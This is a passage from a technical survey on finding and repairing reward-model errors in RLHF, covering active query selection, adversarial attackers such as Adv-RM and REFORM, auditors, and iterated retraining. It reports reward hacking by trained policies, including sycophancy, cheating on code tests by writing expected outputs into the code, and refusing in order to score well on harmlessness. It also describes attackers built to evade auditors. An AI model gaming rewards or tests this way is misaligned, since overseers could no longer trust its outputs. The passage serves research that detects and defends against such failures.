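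The score depends partly on length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its words and falls as the response gets longer. A long response with a high reward therefore tends to show conflict whatever its quality. This might help expose a reward model's bias towards length, or it might waste questions on good long answers.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The annotator can also be a slower and more accurate language model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a preference model on 6,766 human comparisons and sent pairs with high uncertainty scores to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before judging. The uncertainty score uses the same p(1 − p) matrix as Fisher selection. It is high for pairs unlike the training data and low for familiar pairs on which people disagree, where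 a better judge would not help. They used a model that reads both responses together because the scores of separate reward models may differ just by a constant that comparisons do not determine.

The table shows accuracy on two tests of reward models. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Test | No judge | Random 9–11% to judge | Uncertain 9–11% to judge | Random 42–44% to judge | Uncertain 42–44% to judge | All to judge |
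|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, but they still gave higher accuracy than random pairs for the same computation time. On RewardBench, about 540 seconds of computation gave 90.6% accuracy with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones.

The benefit to a trained policy is less clear. On Arena-Hard, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number of random pairs. But when the judge handled a random 6% of pairs, the policy won 26.5%, below the 28.1% it won with no judge. Better labels should not cause such a fall, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

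### When random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active and random selection while training policies with direct preference optimisation on fresh responses from the current policy. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs among those with the largest predicted reward gap, using the reward implied by the policy itself. The table gives average win rates against the starting model on the harmlessness task, over three runs. In each case the same model labelled the pairs and judged the result.

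| Policy | Skywork, random | Skywork, active | GPT-5 mini, random | GPT-5 mini, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection also won with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on general instructions, by 54.7% to 49.0% with GPT-5 as the judge. Each round of active selection took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's fresh responses are already varied and relevant, so almost any sample of them is useful.

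They see protection against collapse as one possible benefit of active selection. When they trained Gemma-2B with a weaker safety judge, random selection lowered scores on standard ability tests by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection did not lower them. In one case with this judge, the policy ended up writing only empty responses while its win rate was above 70%. However, the pattern reversed for Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with another weak judge, where active selection lowered scores by 9.4 points and random selection raised them by 1.1. The standard deviations in these cases are about what one would expect if one run in three collapsed, so chance could explain both results.

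This study conflicts less with the others than its title suggests. Its rule prefers pairs with a large predicted gap, which Fisher selection gives the least weight, and D-optimal design beat a largest-gap rule in Shen and colleagues' tests. Oh and colleagues also trained the policy directly, whereas Zhao and Jun, like Shen and colleagues, fitted small reward models on fixed representations. That setting is much closer to the theory, but it doesn't test whether a better reward model leads to a better policy.

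Random selection should do well when informative pairs are common. If 30% of pairs expose a fault, 500 random comparisons include about 150 of them, and a more sophisticated selection rule would help little. If only 0.1% do, the same sample will probably contain none, as in Das and colleagues' example, and the choice of questions matters a great deal. The effort needed to label each pair matters too. Three minutes of computation per round is a long time when an automatic judge supplies the answers, but negligible when doctors have to read 64 pairs of medical answers.

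Label noise is another reason to favour random selection. People are least consistent when labelling near-ties, which some selection rules deliberately pick, and wrong labels on close calls did the most damage in Wu's experiments. The studies by Shen, Liu and Oh and their colleagues used labels from models, so they do not show how well tired or divided human annotators would label mostly hard cases.

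A developer who chooses comparisons actively still needs some random ones for testing, because a reward model's error rate on the pairs with the least certain predictions is a poor estimate of its error rate on ordinary pairs.

### Confident errors that models share

Most of these rules select comparisons where the reward model is uncertain, so they can miss errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose three reward models have all learned to favour long answers, and each predicts that 98% of people will prefer the longer answer in a certain kind of pair, when only 60% do. The information gain is zero because the models agree, and p(1 − p) is only 0.02. The learner may therefore never query these pairs, although 20 votes would probably reveal the error, since about 8 would favour the shorter answer and the models predict fewer than one.

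In concept learning, a learner can safely skip items on which all the surviving hypotheses agree, because one of those hypotheses is the true rule. But agreement among a few neural networks trained in the same way doesn't make a comparison safe to skip, because the networks are a tiny sample of the functions that fit the data and may all differ from the true reward in the same direction.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that cautious use of several reward models reduced overoptimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when each member's base model was pretrained separately than when members shared pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

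Xu and colleagues' results suggest that many errors lie outside the most uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge left accuracy 6.2 points below the judge's own. All of that shortfall comes from the other 56% of pairs, on which the judge would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate than the preference model. The overall shortfall was larger, at 13.6 points, on pairs whose style favours the wrong answer. The preference model's confidence was often high because it had learned to rely on style.

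Checking a reward model against a second model helps most if the second model was trained differently. Liu and colleagues' conflict score caught the toxic-waste response because the policy had not learned from the same labels as the reward model. But a harmful response that both models favour produces no conflict, and both of their models came from the same pretrained family, Pythia. An adversary trained to write responses on which reward models disagree has the same limitation, because an error they all make produces no disagreement.

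Questions chosen without regard to the reward model's uncertainty can reveal these errors. For example, Singh and colleagues' robot asked about its highest-scoring images. Random questions can reveal any kind of error, but rare errors take many comparisons to find.

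## Searching for responses the reward model misjudges

A developer can find a reward model's rare errors without thousands of random comparisons by getting a language model to write responses that the reward model scores wrongly. An overoptimised policy also produces such responses, but by accident. Searching for them before the real policy training starts lets the developer add them to the reward model's training data and retrain it first.

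People can't judge every response that a large search produces, so the search needs an automatic sign that a response is bad.

### Training an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get this sign from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model that learns to write responses which the reward model under test (the target) scores high and the second model scores low. They rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is then

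target's score − λ × second model's score

provided that the target's score is above its average for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. If it is not, the attacker gets a much lower reward.

The rule needs both the weight λ and the condition on the target's score. If λ were 1, a good response that the two models score at 3 and 1 would earn the attacker 2 points, and so would a bad one that they score at 1 and −1, even though the models disagree only about how good the first response is. Bukharin and colleagues used values of λ from 8 to 12. At 10, the good response earns −7 and the bad one 11. Without the condition on the target's score, a response that both models score as bad, at −2 and −3, would earn 28. In their tests, weighting the two models equally cut the attacker's success rate from 93% to 16%, and dropping the condition cut it to zero.

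A filter then keeps only the responses that still beat the target's average and on which the models' disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level. Without the filter, the success rate was 73%.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether responses are worse when two reward models disagree about them, using a gold reward model to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was almost zero (−0.05) among the starting policy's responses, but −0.70 among the attacker's. Very large disagreement is therefore useful for finding bad responses, but penalising every small disagreement during policy training will mostly add noise.

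### What the attacker found

The experimenters ran Adv-RM against three reward models that did well on RewardBench. The search succeeded if the reward model and a judge ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders. For comparison, they also took responses from a policy trained for too long against each reward model.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, judged by people |
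|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs each, so the 79% could be off by 11 points either way. The judges differ most on the 70-billion-parameter model, where Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors. A developer relying on Llama 405B alone would have dismissed most of the errors that people confirmed. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's responses sometimes fooled the judge as well.

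Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork's gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest one gave high scores to responses without punctuation. Responses that one model misjudged seldom caused errors in another, so a developer has to search each reward model separately rather than reuse a list of known faults.

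Reward models with these faults are overgeneral, meaning they score strange text too high. The overtrained policies rarely wrote such text. In an experiment with a gold reward model, their responses were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting, and only about 1% to 3% scored high with the target reward model and very low with the gold model. The attacker therefore finds much worse responses than ordinary training does, at least when training runs for that long.

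### Retraining on what the attacker found

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each of the attacker's responses with one from the starting policy that scored above that policy's average. They labeled the attacker's response as the worse one, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they trained a new attacker against it. They stopped after two rounds, when the attacker no longer succeeded.

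The repaired 8-billion-parameter reward models were tested by training policies against them. With human preference data, these policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the repair hardly changed the policies' peak quality. The repair mainly gives developers more leeway about when to stop training, which is valuable because they can't see when true quality starts to fall.

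The repair raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only slightly, from 83.29% to 83.99%. Accuracy rose on hard chat questions (61.2% to 64.0%) and fell slightly on easier ones (97.2% to 96.1%). Few of the benchmark's responses are likely to lack punctuation or contain stretches of gibberish, so the score is a poor measure of whether the repair worked.

Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacker's responses are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. A related limit appeared in the game Humans, where labelling hundreds of explosions as failures still did not teach the reward model what a save was.

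The method also takes a lot of computing time. Ordinary training took 224 hours on A100 processors, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM requires another attacker and another reward model, which adds 224 hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that takes less work and leaves most of the network unchanged. It collects pairs in which the reward model scores a response that exploits its faults above a good one, and estimates which directions in the model's internal representation are associated with those faults. It then removes these directions from the weights of the final layer, so they no longer affect the score. The risk is that the same directions also carry information about quality, which the score would lose too.

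### Steering a response word by word

Adv-RM finds only false positives. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM that searches for false negatives as well. They set two conditions for a counterexample:

1. The response clearly belongs to a known class, either preferred or not preferred.
2. The reward model's score contradicts that class.

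To find a false negative, REFORM starts with a policy trained on preference comparisons to write preferred responses. At each step the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The reward model scores the text so far with each token added, and REFORM favours tokens that lower the score, while giving some weight to their probability under the policy. The policy is meant to keep the response good while the choice of tokens lowers its score. To find a false positive, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, and favours tokens that raise the score.

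The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide. But the method doesn't require a second reward model or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

One false negative was a refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank. It began "No you shouldn't try to launch a CybeaR AttaCK", and the reward model gave it −1.2. The dataset's rejected response, which explained ways to carry out the attack, scored 2.1. The odd capitals apparently affected the refusal's score more than its content did.

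Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with asking a language model to change one named attribute, such as harmlessness. Those methods found false positives well enough but mostly failed to find false negatives. REFORM found both, though it missed some false positives. It found more false positives when it chose among ten or more tokens instead of five, but the text was less readable.

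### Which pairs REFORM changes and what it gains

The experiments used two preference datasets about safety, HH-RLHF with 42,537 training pairs and PKU BeaverTails with 75,077. REFORM searches for variants of only the 5% of pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these because earlier work had found that low-loss pairs strongly influence a reward model.

Choosing low-loss pairs means that any successful variant exposes a large error. If the original gap is 4 points, the rewritten good response has to lose more than 4 points to fall below the bad one. The original pair has little effect on the model in training, but a successful variant is a new pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. Low-loss pairs may also have clearer labels than close calls.

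REFORM is supposed to discard variants that do not reverse the order. For HH-RLHF, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, adding two new pairs for every pair selected. Either nearly every variant passed the filter, which is hard to reconcile with the missed false positives, or the reported total includes variants that REFORM should have discarded.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired reward models on test responses that a language model had rewritten in four ways: making them wordier, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. They measured how far the share of correctly ranked pairs fell. On average it fell less for REFORM than for an ordinary reward model or for RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts, although REFORM did slightly worse with capitals. The REFORM counterexamples they published include wordiness, capitals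 and misspellings, so these tests covered faults that the retraining had probably already addressed.

Accuracy on unedited test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 more mistakes and could be due to chance. Policies trained with the repaired models, and responses picked by best-of-16 sampling, were about as good as before or slightly better.

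These results depend on training a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representation raised that only to 52.3%. Counterexamples are unusual by design, so a model trained only on them can lose its ability to judge ordinary text. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) guard against this similarly in *ARES*, by mixing the harmful responses that their reward model misjudged with general helpfulness data and data that discourages refusing harmless requests.

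### Labels that nobody gave

Neither Adv-RM nor REFORM uses human labels for the training pairs it adds. Adv-RM assumes that a response is bad if the second reward model scores it very low. REFORM assumes that a policy trained to write one class of response keeps doing so while the search pushes it towards unusual words. When either assumption fails, the developer trains the reward model on a mislabelled pair that strongly influences it.

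If the second model is biased against short answers, it may score a correct one-line answer at −2 even though the target scores it at 1. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward for this answer is 21, compared with 11 for gibberish that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −1. Adv-RM would then label the short answer as worse than an ordinary one and train the target to share the second model's bias. An attacker that searches for low scores from the second model will find responses that model underrates, as well as ones the target overrates.

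This was probably not the usual outcome, because people confirmed 79% to 100% of the errors in the three large reward models. They could call a pair a tie, so the unconfirmed errors were not necessarily good responses with the wrong label. But if the 79% rate also held for 1,000 training pairs, about 210 labels would lack human support, which is a lot for a method in which the exact number of added pairs matters.

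REFORM's published examples contain more doubtful cases. In one, the user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's rejected answer suggests dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's variant of the preferred answer is a refusal in broken English, which received a reward of −3.6. REFORM labelled this refusal as better than the rejected answer. Someone concerned only with safety might agree, but many people would find both answers bad. In another example, both original responses describe ways to steal personal data. REFORM produced a version full of misspellings and nonsense, which scored 6.0, and labelled it as worse than the preferred original. That version may be less harmful, though, because its instructions would be hard to follow.

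The robustness tests rely on the same kind of assumption. In one example, a wordier version of a preferred text ran for well over 100 words without finishing its sentence, and the original reward model scored it −15.4, compared with 4.6 for the text it was based on. The test counts this as an error because the wordier version is supposed to remain better than the rejected text, but a person reading both might also prefer the rejected one.

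Pathmanathan and Huang used language models to measure how often the variants kept their class, but trained on the variants without removing those that changed class. They note that developers could ask people to label the variants before training. With a set as small as Adv-RM's, this would be quick. At two minutes per pair, one person could check 1,000 pairs in about 33 hours.

The inferred labels probably also get worse from round to round. Suppose a search can reach 95 kinds of bad response and 5 kinds of unusual but good response, and labels them all bad. At first, 95% of its labels are right. If retraining fixes 90 of the bad kinds, 5 bad and 5 good kinds remain, and half of any new labels could be wrong. VICE, the robot method that uses the policy's own outcomes as negatives, has the same problem once the robot starts to succeed.

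It helps to check each response independently, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does when testing rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade responses. An attacker writes a response and names its defect. The attack counts only if the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the response substantially worse. That judge is another model and can be wrong, but it checks for a named defect instead of treating a low score as proof of one.

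Another safeguard is to search only for changes whose effect is known. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) damage a response with typos, swapped words or an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model during training if the damaged copy scores higher than the original. A damaged copy is rarely better than its original, so it is fairly safe to label the original as better, but these labels can teach the reward model only about the kinds of damage the developer thought of.

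### What a failed search shows

Adv-RM stops when its attacker can no longer find responses that the reward model misjudges. The attacker may still have missed some, unlike the teacher in concept learning, which is assumed to know every counterexample.

Adv-RM cannot find a false positive that both of its reward models score highly, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on three faults that reward models are likely to share. The tests measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its summaries were, and how often it passed programming tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. The table gives the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

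| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their own attacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with an auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

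Adv-RM improved results on every measure, but the trained policy still cheated more than nine times as often as the starting policy did. Beigi and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data.

Their own attacker instead competes against an auditor, a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the chance that its high score is deserved. The attacker is trained to earn a high reward without being detected by the auditor, while the auditor trains on the attacker's latest responses and on earlier ones that were hard to detect. When the real policy trains, the system multiplies each reward by the auditor's estimate, raised to a chosen power. This lowers only positive rewards, since multiplying −5 by 0.1 gives −0.5, a higher reward. Developers would therefore need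 to set the reward model's arbitrary zero point carefully.

In these tests, the auditor worked better than retraining the reward model on the same attacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues both designed the auditor and ran the comparison, so other groups still need to repeat it. Their exploit labels are also partly inferred. A response is likely to count as an exploit if it scores above the preferred response and differs from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does. An unusual but better answer could also meet both conditions.

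A search can also fail because it ends too soon. Tamber and colleagues let each search run for up to 512 steps and test up to 256 candidates per step, or about 131,000 texts in all. Each search edited a rejected response until it scored above the chosen one or the steps ran out. The table shows how often the searches succeeded against reward models with 3 billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed searches count as 512 steps.

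| Extra training of the reward model | Typos and moved words | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| On all the methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

The combined training covered typos, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. It made the reward model much harder to fool with typos and gradient-guided swaps, but replacing words with plausible alternatives suggested by another language model still worked 97% of the time. A developer who tested only with gradient-guided swaps would have seen the attack success rate fall by about a third and might have thought the model much safer than it was. A developer with a smaller budget would have seen even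 lower rates, and Tamber and colleagues warn that such tests make a reward model look misleadingly robust.

The 97% may overstate the problem, because it rests on the assumption that an edited response is still worse than the chosen one. Plausible replacements can improve a text, for instance by correcting a wrong date. Dozens of edits chosen only to raise the score will damage a response more often than they improve it, but nobody checked how often each happens.

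A search also finds misjudged responses only among the kinds of text it can produce. Adv-RM's attacker writes natural language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction and found unreadable strings that a leading reward model scored above good answers.

If an attacker fails on all of 128 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at most 2.3% of similar prompts. This bound applies only to that attacker and search budget. It does not limit the reward model's error rate, as random tests would, because the attacker's responses are not a random sample from any population the developer cares about.

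A reward model doesn't have to withstand every search to be useful. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies using reward models trained with and without the combined method. A language model judged the policy trained with the repaired reward model better in 46% of comparisons and worse in 40% to 43%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The repaired models also kept the policies closer to their starting point. The gain is modest, but the method produced it despite having left the smaller reward model vulnerable to nearly every plausible word swap. A policy under a KL penalty searches less freely than an attacker that can edit a response 512 times, and errors the policy can't reach do no harm in that training run.

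A developer therefore learns most from searches that resemble the training to come, and from methods that were not used in the repair. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) orders such tests by strength for reward models that score each step of a solution. It starts with fixed edits, such as rephrasing, then adds token strings optimised to raise the score. Finally, it trains a policy against the reward model and checks whether the policy's answers to mathematics problems become more accurate. This last test needs no inferred labels because the problems have known answers, but for most other kinds of writing, someone still has to judge the policy's output.

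## Retraining the reward model over several rounds

Training any policy against a reward model pushes it toward responses that the model overrates, so developers can use the real policy to find them. They collect human judgements on the policy's new responses, retrain the reward model with them, train the policy again and repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely use a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

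In each round, people judge the current policy's outputs, and these judgements are on-policy data. Adv-RM also alternates between searching for the reward model's errors and correcting them, but it requires a separate attacker and infers its labels instead of collecting them from people.

### Why each repair exposes another error

Suppose a reward model overrates two kinds of bad response by 4.6 points each. The starting policy repeats the question instead of answering it once in 1,000 responses, and omits all punctuation once in 100,000. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.5, the optimal policy makes both kinds about 10,000 times as likely relative to sound answers. People then compare 1,000 random pairs of its responses, and retraining corrects the score for repetition. For each kind of bad response, the last two columns show how many pairs out of 1,000 match it with a sound answer.

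| Policy | Sound answers | Repeats the question | No punctuation | Pairs exposing repetition | Pairs exposing missing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 2 | 0.02 |
| After round 1 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 162 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 91% | Almost none | 9% | Almost none | 165 |

Labellers judging the starting policy's responses would rarely see that the reward model overrates repetition and missing punctuation. Training makes repetition so common that labellers are sure to notice it, but the repetitive responses also displace the ones without punctuation. Once the reward model scores repetition low, responses without punctuation grow from 1% of the total to 9%, and the next batch of comparisons reveals that error too.

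A policy trained too far is a poor source of counterexamples. If 99.9% of its responses repeated the question, only 2 pairs in 1,000 would include a sound answer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a similar case. The experimenters took their best-performing policy, sampled four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the results to the earlier data. Nearly all the policy's responses already had the bias under study, so in most of the new pairs both responses had it. Such pairs dilute the older ones in which only the preferred response had the bias, but they do not contradict it. Over several rounds, the policy's bias grew less, but its win rate also improved less.

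### Feedback during training in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran the loop continuously for simulated robots and Atari games. While the policy was training, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, a task nobody had written a reward function for.

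Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used labels calculated from each task's true reward, with five runs per robot task and three per game. A version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training did poorly. In Pong, its policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

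The likely reason is that an untrained player loses almost every point. Comparisons of its clips train the reward model to penalize missing the ball, but give it little information about the value of getting the ball past the opponent. This gap only matters once the policy can return the ball reliably, and by then this version has stopped collecting comparisons.

In the full method, the rate of questions fell in inverse proportion to training time, so the reward model received as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. This schedule gave the model a reasonable start and left some labels for behaviour that appeared late in training.

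The choice of questions had a less consistent effect than their timing. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked about those on which the networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks this rule gave worse results than random selection. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation to choosing questions by the expected value of the answer.

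### Weekly updates to a language model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to language models at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to an assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, the developers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and used them to train new policies.

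"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of good responses in the data. It tested reliability without a gold reward model by splitting the comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed on the policy's progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Comparing responses from a policy trained to score highly should fill the gap in the data, because most of those responses lie in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

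The first policies trained this way also had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier ones, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two policies, each using a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model's data came only from early models, while the second's was divided equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of best-of-n sampling.

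Later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the responses had improved and differed in subtler ways. If so, each new label is more likely to be wrong, since annotators are least consistent when comparing responses of similar quality. Retraining also did not make the reward models fully reliable, and their predictions still did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the policies.

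Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so Bai and colleagues kept the comparisons varied by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds. A problem with their harmlessness data was harder to fix. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of the two, which explored bad behaviour thoroughly but produced few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The reward model learned what to avoid, and a policy could score very well on harmlessness by refusing. As with the explosions in the game Humans, more bad examples would not have shown the model what a good one looked like, but more training on helpfulness prompts partly corrected the problem.

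### Four rounds against a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured overoptimisation from one round to the next, which neither study above did. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million in most experiments and 160 million in others. In each of four rounds, they collected one comparison on each of 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same base model, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran every method eight times except one, which they ran four times. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies could move far from their starting point.

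In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below zero. That is about 0.8 nats per token for a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens. The table compares this round with three ways of choosing the reward model's data in the fourth round. In all four cases, the policy began from the original model and trained against a single reward model.

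| Reward model's training data | Comparisons | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4, latest comparisons only (four runs) | 1,000 | Stays positive |
| Round 4, equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Stays positive, slightly higher |
| Round 4, all comparisons | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first two rows show that fresh comparisons help even when the total number stays the same. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons of the third policy's responses prevented a collapse, while one trained on 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses did not. Keeping all comparisons worked best, but much of that advantage probably comes from having four times as much data, because a mixed sample of 1,000 did only slightly better than the latest 1,000. Wolf and colleagues call the benefit of keeping all comparisons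 dramatic in their introduction, but their curves show a consistent, moderate lead.

When all comparisons were kept, the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed in every round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL. That makes sense because each reward model's newest data come from the previous policy, and a policy that trains for long enough eventually produces responses unlike those data too.

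The models were small, and the gold model's labels lacked the inconsistency of human labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how many rounds a large language model would need.

### Why dropping old comparisons can bring old errors back

In the example of the two faults, the policy after round 2 almost never repeats the question. If the developer trains the next reward model from scratch on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, 165 of them penalise missing punctuation and none penalises repetition. The new model may then overrate repetition again, in which case the next policy will go back to repeating the question. The rounds could alternate between the two faults indefinitely. Keeping all 3,000 comparisons preserves the 162 that exposed repetition, while a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the three rounds preserves about 55 of them.

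Wolf and colleagues did not test whether particular errors came back. Mixed samples did better than the latest comparisons alone, which is consistent with errors returning, but the advantage was small and the latest-only result comes from just four runs. Pathmanathan and Huang saw a clearer loss. When they continued training a reward model on new counterexamples alone, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

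Many versions of the loop keep the comparisons from all earlier rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the loop formally and refits the reward model to every comparison since the first round. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also added new judgements to the old ones, over two rounds in which people asked a simulated agent to build towers. Keeping old comparisons requires more training. Over four rounds of 1,000 new comparisons each, the developer processes 10,000 comparisons, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. Human judgements usually cost far more than this extra training.

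A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of the old data. In the example, the round 2 reward model still scores repetition low, so taking the lowest score across all the models would stop the fault from returning. Wolf and colleagues tried taking the lowest score, averaging the scores, and averaging the models' weights to make a single model. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, taking the lowest score and averaging the scores both improved results substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all comparisons.

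### Restarting the policy

The next round of policy training can start from the last round's policy or from the original model. Using the last round's policy saves computation and keeps what that policy has learned, including unwanted behavior.

Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same sampling of old data improved every round. Wolf and colleagues blame the continued policies' failure on a loss of variety in their responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, so a better reward model does little to help a policy that has almost stopped writing sound answers.

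They also tried a compromise that starts each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the method could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting, however, makes the policy relearn everything in each round, so it can never build on a good result.

### Why the rounds may not settle

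Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on people's judgements of the policy it produces would give the same reward model. Earlier work in that field proved that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

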